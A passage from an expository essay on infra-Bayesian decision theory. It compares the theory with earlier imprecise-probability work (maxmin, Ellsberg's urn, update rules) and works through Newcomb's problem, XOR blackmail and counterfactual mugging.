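Both rules are reasonable for an agent that knows nothing about the probabilities. Maxmin reduces to Wald's rule when the credal set contains every distribution, as Troffaes notes, and ex-post expected regret reduces to the older regret rule in the same case. The two rules fail because they cannot use a known probability. Infra-Bayesianism can use one, but so can maxmin and the other rules in the table.

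The test can also expose mistakes in a definition. Suppose someone defining a prior over laws mistakenly pooled the hypotheses into one set instead of averaging them. The agent would then press right twice on the machine with two buttons, while a Bayesian with even odds would try the left button. A comparison on two one-member hypotheses would reveal the error. The proof also raises confidence that the definitions are sound, because it was not obvious beforehand that a formalism with scale factors, added constants and a two-step update would give back Bayes' rule.

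A program can contain errors even when the mathematics is right, so the comparison is worth running in software too. Aryal and colleagues did this and found that the two agents' curves coincided. But the comparison would miss some serious errors. If a programmer typed "max" in place of "min", the agent would assume the best about everything it doesn't know. It would still match the Bayesian agent exactly when the set has only one member, because the maximum and minimum are then equal. On the menu with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, it would choose A for its best case of 7, while a correct maxmin agent would choose B.

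Special cases are useful for more than supporting a theory. For example, Kosoy's bandit problems include ordinary linear bandits, so a known limit on how well any algorithm can do in the ordinary problem also applies to hers.

### The Newtonian limit

The Stanford Encyclopedia compares imprecise probability to relativity and strict Bayesianism to Newtonian mechanics, since the two theories in each pair are almost indistinguishable in ordinary circumstances. Physicists count agreement with Newton as an achievement of general relativity, so the comparison seems to support the argument from special cases. However, the reduction of relativity to Newtonian mechanics and the reduction of imprecise probability to strict Bayesianism differ in how easily they could have failed.

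Einstein's field equations say that the curvature of spacetime is proportional to the matter and energy in it, $G_{\mu\nu} = \kappa T_{\mu\nu}$. Their form does not give the value of the constant $\kappa$, and they make no mention of a gravitational force or an inverse-square law. When gravity is weak and matter moves slowly, a calculation reduces them to

$$\nabla^2 \Phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa c^4 \rho,$$

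where $\Phi$ plays the part of Newton's gravitational potential, $\rho$ is the density of matter and $c$ is the speed of light. Newton's theory has $\nabla^2 \Phi = 4\pi G \rho$. The two match if $\kappa = 8\pi G / c^4$, and for no other value.

The calculation could have produced an equation of the wrong form, which no value of $\kappa$ would have corrected. While searching for his equations in 1912 and 1913, Einstein dropped some candidates partly because he believed they lacked the Newtonian limit. The match also fixed $\kappa$, so nothing remained to adjust when the theory was applied to Mercury, and it gave the 43 arcseconds per century by which the planet's orbit departs from the Newtonian prediction.

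By contrast, the infra-Bayesian rule reduces to expected utility for a single distribution because the minimum of one number is that number. This reduction also doesn't determine which larger set an agent uses when its evidence is less complete. An agent that chooses A at $p = 0.5$ may then have any margin around 0.5, and the size of that margin can change its choice, as it did with the two-button machine.

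The Newtonian limit alone did not single out general relativity. Gunnar Nordström's rival theory of 1913 had the same limit but got Mercury's orbit wrong. Theories of choice have a further difficulty because, according to the encyclopedia, they are meant to prescribe how people ought to reason as well as describe how they do. An observation like that of Mercury's orbit cannot show whether B was the right choice from the menu.

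### Agreement that an agent has to learn

A more demanding kind of agreement concerns agents that start with a set of distributions and then receive evidence. If the evidence comes from a stable source, one would expect their choices to approach those of someone who knows the true distribution. The size of the initial set doesn't guarantee this, and some methods fail to achieve it.

Halpern and Leung illustrate the problem with a delivery robot that has fallen down a flight of stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken or ten are, depending on the height of the stairs. Continuing the delivery is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in both cases, and opening the container to check is worth 5,001 in the first case and −4,999 in the second. If the set contains both hypotheses, the robot goes back under maxmin. Under ex-post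 regret it checks, since checking falls at most 4,999 short of the best choice, while either alternative could fall 10,000 short.

A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Applying Bayes' rule to each hypothesis separately doesn't change the maxmin choice, because each hypothesis still specifies the same number of broken cupcakes. Maxmin would send the robot back even if the first 990 were intact. With Halpern and Leung's weights, the report lowers the weight of the ten-cupcake hypothesis to about 0.385. The worst weighted regret of continuing drops to about 3,850, below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. As evidence from a stable source accumulates, the weights concentrate on the distributions closest to the true one, and the rule converges to expected utility.

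Whether an infra-Bayesian agent learns in this example depends on how its designer sets up the hypotheses. If each hypothesis is a separate law and the agent has a prior over the two, the agent is a Bayesian and learns from the report. If one law contains both hypotheses, the agent goes back even after 990 intact cupcakes, because continuing would have a slightly negative expected reward under the ten-cupcake hypothesis and going back guarantees 0. The cautious choice may be right if the agent can't assign odds to the hypotheses, but then its behaviour doesn't converge to expected utility.

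### The case for an easy test

The best defence of the one-member test is that a theory has to pass it. Expected utility works well for coins, dice, insurance tables and well-tested machines. If a proposed replacement led to different choices in those cases, its users would have to explain why, and most would rightly drop it. The test is worth applying for this reason, even though passing it does little to support a theory.

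It is also fair to judge the proponents by the argument they make. Diffractor and Vanessa base their case on environments that none of the agent's hypotheses describes exactly. They set out three requirements for a theory of worst-case choice over a set of environments: updating should not make an agent abandon a good plan, hypotheses that behave identically should count as one, and the theory should cover problems in which the outcome depends on the agent's policy. They do not list agreement with expected utility as a requirement.

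The requirement on updating distinguishes between rules that the one-member case cannot, since they all reduce to Bayes' rule there. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and doesn't randomize. Always saying "tails" earns an average of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while naming the side that came up earns 1 and 0.25. Under maxmin, the agent should therefore always say "tails".

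Suppose the coin lands heads. For an agent that applies Bayes' rule to each environment separately, saying "heads" is now worth 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Both answers have a lowest value of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the expected reward from the tails branch, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, and weights rewards in the heads branch by its original probability of one half. Saying "heads" then has a lowest value of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a lowest value of 0.5, so the agent says "tails", as it had planned.

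## What the theory of imprecise probability had already established

Much of what looks distinctive in infra-Bayesianism predates it. Long before 2020, economists and statisticians had encountered this problem of people making a plan and then preferring to abandon it after learning more, and one of their solutions was equivalent to the infra-Bayesian update. They had also worked out which conditions on a person's preferences lead to maxmin, and when maximizing expected utility under a single distribution would lead to the same choice.

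### Ellsberg's choices

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a set of bets that many people rank in a way no single probability distribution allows. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. If every winning bet pays 120, the expected reward of a bet equals the number of balls that win it.

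A person first chooses between a bet on black and a bet on red, then between a bet that wins on black or yellow and a bet that wins on red or yellow. Many people pick black in the first choice and the bet on red or yellow in the second. Both times they pick the bet whose number of winning balls they know, which is 40 for black and 80 for red or yellow.

Let $b$, $r$ and $y$ be the probabilities of the three colours. Someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers betting on black to betting on red must have $b > r$. If the same person prefers betting on red or yellow to betting on black or yellow, then $r + y > b + y$, so $r > b$. No distribution satisfies both inequalities. Risk aversion doesn't explain the choices, because all four bets have the same two prizes, so anyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers the larger prize will choose the bet more likely to win it.

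Maxmin does fit. Hanany and Klibanoff consider a person whose credal set runs from 30 to 50 red balls:

| Bet wins on | Worth with 30 red balls | Worth with 50 red balls | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Red | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Red or yellow | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The bet on red does worst when red balls are scarce, and the bet on black or yellow does worst when they are plentiful.

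According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many, but by no means all, experimental subjects choose as Ellsberg described, and some experiments suggest the pattern is rarer than people had thought. It also describes a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet usually has some advantage, so people may act as if the other side could tamper with the unknown part of the urn. A game with such an opponent can produce Ellsberg's choices even when every player has precise probabilities. The choices are therefore good evidence that expected utility, applied to the urn alone, misdescribes many people, but weaker evidence that a rational agent needs a set of distributions.

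### The conditions behind maxmin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper behind their 1989 article, state the conditions on preference that lead to the rule. The conditions use mixtures, which are lotteries with known odds between options. There are six:

1. Order: the person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive.
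2. Certainty-independence: if one option is better than another, it stays better when the person mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same constant option, meaning one that gives the same result in every state.
3. Continuity: if $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and some other mixture is worse.
4. Monotonicity: an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
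5. Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all options.

The first five hold exactly when the person chooses by maxmin over some credal set, and adding the sixth makes the set unique.

Certainty-independence is the condition that departs from expected utility. It covers only mixtures with a constant reward, while the classical independence axiom covers mixtures with any third option. On Ellsberg's urn, suppose the person mixes the bet on black and the bet on red, half and half, with a certain 40. Their lower expectations become 40 and 35, so the person still prefers black. If each bet is mixed with a bet on yellow instead, the preference reverses. The mixture of black and yellow has a lower expectation of 35, half the value of the bet on black or yellow, while the mixture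 of red and yellow has a lower expectation of 40. This happens because yellow balls are plentiful exactly when red balls are scarce, so a bet on yellow offsets the uncertainty in a bet on red. A constant reward can't do this, which is why Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict the axiom to constants.

Restoring full independence shrinks the credal set to a single distribution. Maxmin and expected utility therefore differ by one axiom, at least for an agent that makes a single choice and learns nothing along the way. Gilboa and Schmeidler do not claim the underlying idea as their own, and they cite Smith's 1961 proposal to use an interval of priors. They note that their conditions also support Wald's minimax criterion if one reads the set as the possible distributions in a statistical problem.

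### The least favourable distribution

A Bayesian with the right distribution can often make the same choice as a maxmin agent. On the earlier menu of A, B and C, playing A with probability 9/19 and C otherwise earns 90/19, or about 4.74, in either state. A Bayesian who gives state 1 the probability 9/19 values A and C at 90/19 each and B at 3.5, so no option or mixture is worth more to this agent than that mixture of A and C.

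That also proves the mixture is the maxmin choice. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 contains 9/19, so no choice can guarantee more than 90/19 over the whole range, and the mixture guarantees exactly that. The distribution with $p = 9/19$ is least favourable, because the best expected reward for an agent that knows $p$ is lowest there.

The general result is the minimax theorem. If $\delta$ runs over the agent's decision rules and $R_\delta$ is the reward from following $\delta$, then under suitable conditions

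$$\max_{\delta}\,\min_{\mu \in K} E_\mu[R_\delta] \;=\; \min_{\mu \in K}\,\max_{\delta} E_\mu[R_\delta].$$

On the left, the agent commits to a rule and then faces the worst distribution for it. On the right, the agent knows the distribution and chooses the best rule for it. Knowing the distribution can't make the agent worse off, so the right side is never smaller.

Grünwald and Halpern prove a version of the theorem, in terms of losses, in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2011). They assume finitely many observations, outcomes and actions, a closed set of distributions, and an agent that may randomize. They also need the state not to depend on how the agent's coin lands, a condition that fails in some betting games. Without randomizing, equality fails on the menu above, where the left side is 3.5, from choosing B, and the right side is still 4.74. The least favourable distribution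 belongs to the set if the set is also convex, but otherwise it may be only a mixture of members.

Under these conditions, every one-off maxmin choice also maximises expected utility under some single distribution. This limits how far a single choice can support using sets, but the set isn't redundant, because the distribution may not single out the maxmin choice. For example, a Bayesian with $p = 9/19$ is indifferent between A, C and every mixture of the two, including the cautious one. They could just as well play A outright, which is worth only 3 if $p$ turns out to be 0.3.

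The supporting distribution also changes with the menu. In Ellsberg's choice between black and red, a Bayesian who picks black must expect no more than 40 red balls. In the choice between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", a Bayesian who picks "red or yellow" must expect at least 40. Expecting exactly 40 allows both choices only because it makes the two options in each choice equally good, but Ellsberg's subjects had a definite preference each time.

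### When updating reverses a plan

None of these results involves an agent that learns something halfway through. Hanany and Klibanoff add that step to Ellsberg's urn by having the agent learn, after the draw, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the game ends and the agent receives a fixed amount. Otherwise, the agent bets on black or red and receives 120 for a correct bet.

If yellow pays nothing, the agent chooses between the bet on black and the bet on red. It should plan to say "black", which is worth 40, while "red" is worth 30. If yellow pays 120, the agent chooses between the bet on black or yellow and the bet on red or yellow. It should then plan to say "red", which is worth 80, while "black" is worth 70.

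Suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and applies Bayes' rule to every member of its set. If the urn has 30 red balls, 70 balls remain possible and the probability of black is 4/7. If it has 50, 90 remain possible and the probability of black is 4/9. A bet on black is now worth at least $120 \times 4/9 \approx 53.3$ and a bet on red at least $120 \times 3/7 \approx 51.4$, so the agent bets on black whatever yellow would have paid. If yellow pays 120, the agent had planned to bet on red, which guaranteed 80 at the outset. An agent that will switch to black can count on only 70. Letting it choose by tossing a fair coin doesn't help. Once yellow is ruled out, the toss guarantees an expected payoff of 60, so the agent would toss, although betting on red was still the best plan.

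Hanany and Klibanoff conclude that any agent that considers only what can still happen must give up one of Ellsberg's two choices. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the remaining bets are the same in both versions of the game, so it must bet the same way in both.

Grünwald and Halpern give a starker case, in which an agent predicts whether a quantity $Y$ is 0 or 1 and earns 1 if it is right. The agent knows that $Y$ is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it sees another quantity $X$, but it doesn't know how $X$ and $Y$ are related. Always predicting 1 earns 2/3 on average. But if the agent updates every distribution in its set, then whichever value of $X$ it sees, the probability that $Y$ is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. The maxmin response is to guess by flipping a fair coin, which earns 1/2 on average. Before looking, the agent would therefore give up as much as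 1/6 in expected reward to avoid seeing $X$. Statisticians call this widening of the range dilation, and it can't happen with a single distribution. In that case, free information never lowers the expected reward of an agent that uses it well.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining a bookie who picks the distribution from the set. If the bookie has to pick before the observation, the agent's best strategy is the plan it would make at the outset. If the bookie can wait for the observation, the best strategy is to update every member of the set and then apply maxmin. The reversal comes from planning against the first bookie and acting against the second. With only one distribution in the set, the bookie has no choice to make, so the timing doesn't matter. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most agents face no bookie, but the comparison shows that an agent has to decide what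 its worst case may depend on.

They also prove when the two methods agree. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking one member's probabilities for the observations and, separately for each observation, any member's conditional probabilities. If the set is rectangular, any rule that is optimal after updating every member was also optimal as a plan, whatever the rewards. If every member also gives every observation a positive probability, every optimal plan remains optimal after the update. These results cover one observation and finitely many possibilities. The economists Epstein and Schneider had introduced rectangularity in 2003 for longer sequences.

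Making the set of distributions for Ellsberg's urn rectangular would be a poor fix. The agent would never change its mind, but it would lose some of what it knows and no longer make Ellsberg's choice. The enlarged set would contain a distribution that takes the probability of yellow, 1/4, from the urn with 50 red balls, and the probability of black if the ball is not yellow, 4/7, from the urn with 30 red balls. Black then has a probability of 3/7, as if about 51 balls were black, although the agent knows that there are 40. When yellow pays 120, planning to bet on black is worth 70 on this larger set and planning to bet on red only about 68.6, so the agent would plan to bet on black instead of red.

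### An objection from two bets in a row

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that sequences of choices count against having imprecise beliefs at all. In his example, an agent knows in advance that it will be offered two bets. One loses 10 if a coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails. The other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both brings in 5 for certain, so a rational agent should not refuse both. Elga claimed that an agent with precise probabilities will never refuse both, but that no good decision rule for sets of probabilities guarantees this.

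If the probability of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, each bet by itself has a lower expectation of −5, so a maxmin agent that considers each offer in isolation refuses both. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replies that this calculation is wrong for an agent that knows the second offer is coming, because the payoff from one decision depends on the other. If the agent has accepted the first bet, refusing the second leaves it with a lower expectation of −5, while accepting it guarantees 5, so it accepts. The agent can foresee this at the first offer, so it compares a certain 5 with the 0 it would get by refusing, and accepts the first bet too.

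Chandler also points out that Elga's proof concerned only E-admissibility, one of the more permissive decision rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Elga has since conceded in an erratum that some rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets. Elga's objection therefore fails against maxmin, but only because the agent in his example learns nothing about the coin between the offers. On Ellsberg's urn, an agent that updates every member of its set can predict that it will abandon its plan, but can prevent this only by binding itself in advance.

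### The infra-Bayesian update with several members

The infra-Bayesian update removes the reversal because it keeps the value of the excluded branches. In the earlier notation, where $L$ marks the histories that fit the observation and $g$ is the reward on the rest, the updated value of a reward $f$ before normalization is

$$\min_{\mu \in K}\big(E_\mu[Lf] + E_\mu[(1-L)g]\big).$$

This is the initial lower expectation of a plan that earns $f$ if the observation occurs and $g$ if it doesn't. Normalization preserves the order of these values, so the agent ranks its remaining options as it ranked the corresponding plans.

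On the urn, when yellow pays 120, the stored value is the number of yellow balls:

| Red balls in the urn | Stored from yellow | Total for betting on black | Total for betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| 50 | 30 | 70 | 80 |

The lower expectations are 70 for black and 80 for red, so the agent bets on red, as it had planned. If yellow pays nothing, the stored values are 0, the lower expectations are 40 for black and 30 for red, and the agent bets on black.

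The drawback is that the updated belief depends on what the agent wants. Two agents can start from the same credal set, hear the same news and end up with different beliefs because yellow would have paid them different amounts. Someone with other goals could use a Bayesian's updated distribution unchanged, but an infra-Bayesian agent's updated belief is tailored to its own rewards.

It also depends on the plan for the excluded branches. In the coin example that Diffractor and Vanessa use, the agent says "tails" after heads because it would also have said "tails" after tails. Suppose it had instead committed to saying "heads" after tails, which they describe as a bad move. The value stored from the tails branch would be 0 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. After heads, the lowest value would then be 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails". The best answer changes to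 "heads", although the coin, the environments and the rewards are the same. An agent therefore has to remember, or work out again, what it would have done in situations that never arose.

Hanany and Klibanoff show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable for maxmin agents in general. Their own repair applies Bayes' rule to only some members of the set, chosen according to the choice problem. When yellow pays nothing, they keep urns with at most 40 red balls, and when it pays 120, they keep urns with at least 40. An urn with exactly 40 would serve in both cases, so they add a third option to show that no rule can ignore the choice problem. This option pays about 63 on either black or red and leaves the payment for yellow as it was. The best plans stay the same, but to preserve them the update must now keep only urns with fewer than about 36 red balls in one case and more than about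 44 in the other, so no urn can serve in both.

Gilboa and Schmeidler had proposed a family of update rules in 1993 that works much like the infra-Bayesian one. As the economist Pires describes them, each rule fixes an option $h$. To compare $f$ with $g$ after an observation, the rule replaces both with $h$ on the event that the observation excluded, then checks which result was better before the observation. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured the rule in which $h$ is the best possible prize. This is equivalent to keeping only the distributions that made the observation most likely and applying Bayes' rule to those.

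On the urn, that means keeping only the case of 50 red balls, since it makes "not yellow" most likely. A bet on red is then worth about 66.7 and a bet on black about 53.3, so the agent bets on red. This fits its plan when yellow pays 120, because 120 is the best prize. When yellow pays nothing, the agent had planned to bet on black, so betting on red reverses its plan. The agent avoids reversals only if $h$ is what it would actually have received, which is how the infra-Bayesian update uses $h$.

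Economists have not settled on one rule for updating a set of probability distributions. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes that an agent should keep the conditional beliefs it is more confident in and give up the others. Updating every member of the set and keeping only the most likely members are both special cases. Hill's rule is meant to avoid the trouble these two rules have when the agent starts in complete ignorance. For example, if a hypothesis could initially have any probability from 0 to 1, updating every member typically leaves every probability possible, however much evidence arrives.

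### What Kosoy counts as new

In a 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy said she took credal sets and the maxmin rule from imprecise probability. She acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update rule. She listed the theory's contributions as the mathematical form of the update, its combination with reinforcement learning, and the application to Newcomb-like problems.

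Kosoy said that Gilboa and Schmeidler had described their update in terms of orderings of policies. She and Appel described it with sets of scaled measures and added constants, or equivalently with a function that gives each reward its worst value. Part of this equivalence is also older. For credal sets, Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1986 proof derives such a function from the agent's preferences and then recovers the set from it.

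But credal sets are not enough to represent beliefs after an update. Suppose yellow pays 60. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, a bet of 120 on black and a bet of 120 on red both have a value of 55, including what the agent stored from yellow. If the agent mixes each bet half and half with a guaranteed 0, black is worth 35 and red 40. If it mixes them with a guaranteed 120, black is worth 80 and red 75. The agent is indifferent between the original bets, but prefers red after mixing with 0 and black after mixing with 120, which certainty-independence forbids. By Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, no credal set can produce these preferences, whereas an infradistribution can represent them compactly.

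The work on reinforcement learning extends regret bounds, which limit how far an agent's reward can fall short of a stated benchmark, to hypotheses that are sets. It does the same for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. None of the results above on axioms, least favourable distributions or single updates provides such a bound. Kosoy said that in Newcomb-like problems, infra-Bayesian agents behave more or less as they should under functional decision theory, where an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure is run or predicted.

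## Newcomb-like problems with known rules: policy choice or sets of probabilities?

Unlike standard agents, infra-Bayesian agents compare whole policies and use sets of distributions, both of which could help with Newcomb-like problems. When the agent knows the rules of the problem, the sets are unnecessary. An agent that has one distribution for each policy and maximizes ordinary expected utility makes the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent in the standard examples, and does better in a single round with the light machine.

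### Newcomb's problem and its disputed answer

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is never wrong.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If the box is full with probability $q$, taking it alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, so the causal theory recommends both boxes whatever $q$ is. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the expected utility conditional on taking it. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that takes one box can expect 1,000,000 and an agent that takes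 both can expect 1,000, so the evidential theory recommends one box. With these prizes, it recommends one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Kosoy told Filan (2021) that something must be wrong with the causal theory, because people who take one box get a million and people who take both get 1,000. Many philosophers disagree. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports a wider gap among 48 decision theorists, of whom 73% favoured both boxes and 21% favoured one. So recommending one box counts in a theory's favour only for people who already think it is the right choice, and most of these decision theorists would count it against the theory.

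*On Functional Decision Theory*, by a decision theorist who refereed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's paper on the theory, explains why the two sides have trouble settling the matter. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. The referee thinks you should obviously pay. According to functional decision theory, you should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably never have threatened someone who would refuse. The referee admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

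Who ends up richer doesn't settle it either, because the answer depends on which agents one compares. If the boxes' contents are the same, agents who take both always get 1,000 more, but among all agents entering the experiment, those who will take one box leave with more. The referee agrees that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But the referee adds that even then, an environment could punish agents for using functional decision theory, and an engineer could instead deter blackmail by building a causal agent too proud to pay.

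Infra-Bayesianism comes from research on how to build AI systems, so it is natural to compare policies as an engineer would, and Gelb does so in the last part of her exposition. By this standard, the best policy is the one that earns the most when the predictor foresees it. A reader who rejects the standard has no reason to count the results below as successes.

### Two harder cases

Causal and evidential decision theory choose differently in Newcomb's problem, but by the engineer's standard each fails on some problem. In XOR blackmail, an agent's house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would do a million dollars of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the termites are there and can predict what the agent will do. He sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay.

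An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever it has no termites, which is 99% of the time, while an agent that would refuse gets it only when it has termites. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house is sound, so the evidential theory recommends paying 1,000 rather than expecting to lose a million. The causal theory recommends refusing, because the payment doesn't affect the termites. Refusing is correct, since the expected cost of the paying policy is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990, and that of the refusing policy is 10,000.

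Both theories fail in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After heads, paying only loses 100 dollars, so both theories recommend refusing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that an agent following either theory would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

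Nesov's agent has no such chance, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Nesov asked whether giving up 100 dollars for a purely counterfactual benefit really counts as winning. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would agree to pay if the predictor were a regular part of the environment and often asked such questions.

A defender of the standard theories could reply that the agent loses only because it cannot bind itself in advance. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued similarly about other cases, saying that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) suggests rejecting that argument, partly because of what it would imply for other debates in decision theory. The reply is weak anyway for someone designing an agent,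 since an agent that pays without a binding contract doesn't need the chance to sign one.

### Storing the prediction in the state

Gelb describes a Newcomb-like problem by a rule that determines the probabilities of the next observation from the policy the predictor foresees and the observations so far. Each complete history also has a loss between 0 and 1. Losses are more convenient than rewards here because of how her construction treats contradictions.

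An ordinary environment has no place for such a rule, as Kosoy explained to Filan, because it responds only to actions and observations. Gelb gets round this by putting a predicted policy into the hidden state of the world. Her model then works as follows:

1. At the start of a round, the state holds a predicted policy. The model leaves open which one, so every policy is a possible prediction.
2. As long as the agent's actions match the stored policy, the state keeps that policy, and the rule of the problem gives the probabilities of the next observation.
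3. If an action contradicts the stored policy, the model allows no next state at all. The probability of that branch drops to zero and doesn't go anywhere else, so the total falls below 1.
4. When the round ends, the prediction is open again.

Gelb interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. Let $P_{\pi'}(h)$ be the probability of the history $h$ for an agent that follows the policy $\pi'$ and whose predictor foresees it, and let $C_\pi$ be the set of histories whose actions fit the policy $\pi$. For a single round, the loss that the model assigns to $\pi$ is

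$$\ell(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \sum_{h \in C_\pi} P_{\pi'}(h)\,L(h).$$

The maximum runs over all predictions $\pi'$, right or wrong. A history that fits the prediction but not the agent's actual policy drops out of the sum and adds no loss. Since no loss is the best possible result, a contradiction can only lower the loss under a prediction, so an agent that plans for the largest loss never has to guard against the contradictory branch itself.

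In Newcomb's problem, this leaves two of the four combinations:

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | Loss 0 | Contradiction |
| Agent takes both | Contradiction | Loss 1 |

The largest remaining loss is 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

Credal sets can't express this, because every member of a credal set has a total probability of 1. Infradistributions can. Suppose a wrong prediction leaves a total probability of $\lambda$, spread in proportion to a distribution $\mu$. If the reward is $f = 1 - L$, the prediction gives the policy the value

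$$1 - \lambda E_\mu[L] = \lambda E_\mu[f] + (1 - \lambda),$$

which is a scaled measure with an added constant. The constant means that the lost probability counts as if it had earned the highest possible reward.

### The Nirvana device

An older version of the construction used that idea explicitly. Diffractor and Vanessa turned a policy-dependent problem into a family of environments, each with one deterministic policy written into it. If the agent acts against the written policy, it goes to "Nirvana", a state of high or infinite reward. With infinite reward, an environment that gives the agent any chance of reaching Nirvana has infinite expected reward and can't be the worst case. The worst case must therefore be an environment whose written policy the agent never violates. In Newcomb's problem, that is the environment where the prediction is correct.

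Diffractor and Vanessa describe two forms of Nirvana. The form with infinite reward can capture any problem of choosing a policy after some repairs, but the mathematics becomes ugly. The form that gives a reward of 1 in every later step is more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems. Within a single round, Gelb's missing probability has the same effect as this finite form.

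The infinite kind works only if the agent can't randomize. If it tossed a coin to choose between one box and both, it would have an even chance of contradicting either prediction. Its expected reward would then be infinite, so the toss would look better than either choice, even though it wouldn't actually bring that reward.

Kosoy told Filan that she first introduced infinite reward as an ad hoc device and later found a reason for it. If the theory also allows empty sets of distributions, an impossible event is a transition to the empty set. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so an impossible event gets infinite reward. A later comment on Diffractor and Vanessa's text likewise describes the device as a former "weird hack that happens to work" that now follows from the mathematics.

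Neither version excludes a wrong prediction if the agent never reaches the situation in which its action would contradict that prediction. This can happen when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

### The three cases in numbers

For XOR blackmail, Gelb sets the loss at 0 for losing nothing, 0.001 for losing 1,000 and 1 for losing a million. For counterfactual mugging, the loss is 0 for winning 10,000, 10,000/10,100 (about 0.990) for getting nothing, and 1 for losing 100. Each problem has two relevant policies, so there is only one wrong prediction for each.

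| Problem | Policy | Loss if the prediction is right | Loss left if it is wrong | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Take one box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomb | Take both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

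If an agent pays the mugger and the predictor foresees this, the agent loses 100 on heads (a loss of 1) and wins 10,000 on tails (a loss of 0), so its expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the predictor wrongly expects a refusal, paying on heads contradicts the prediction, so that half of the probability disappears. On tails the agent gets nothing, which leaves 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495. The larger of the two expected losses is 0.5, well below the 0.990 for refusing.

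In XOR blackmail, the blackmailer may wrongly expect a refusing agent to pay. A letter then arrives 99% of the time, and the agent's refusal contradicts the prediction. The other 1% of the time, there are termites and no letter, for an expected loss of 0.01. The correct prediction gives the same loss, so the wrong one does no harm.

In every row, the last column equals the loss under the correct prediction, so the infra-Bayesian agent takes one box, refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger. The correct prediction is always among those the model allows, so $\ell(\pi)$ is never lower than the policy's true expected loss. To check that the model ranks the best policy first, it is therefore enough to show that this policy's $\ell$ equals its true expected loss, because no other policy can then have a lower $\ell$.

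### The same answers without sets

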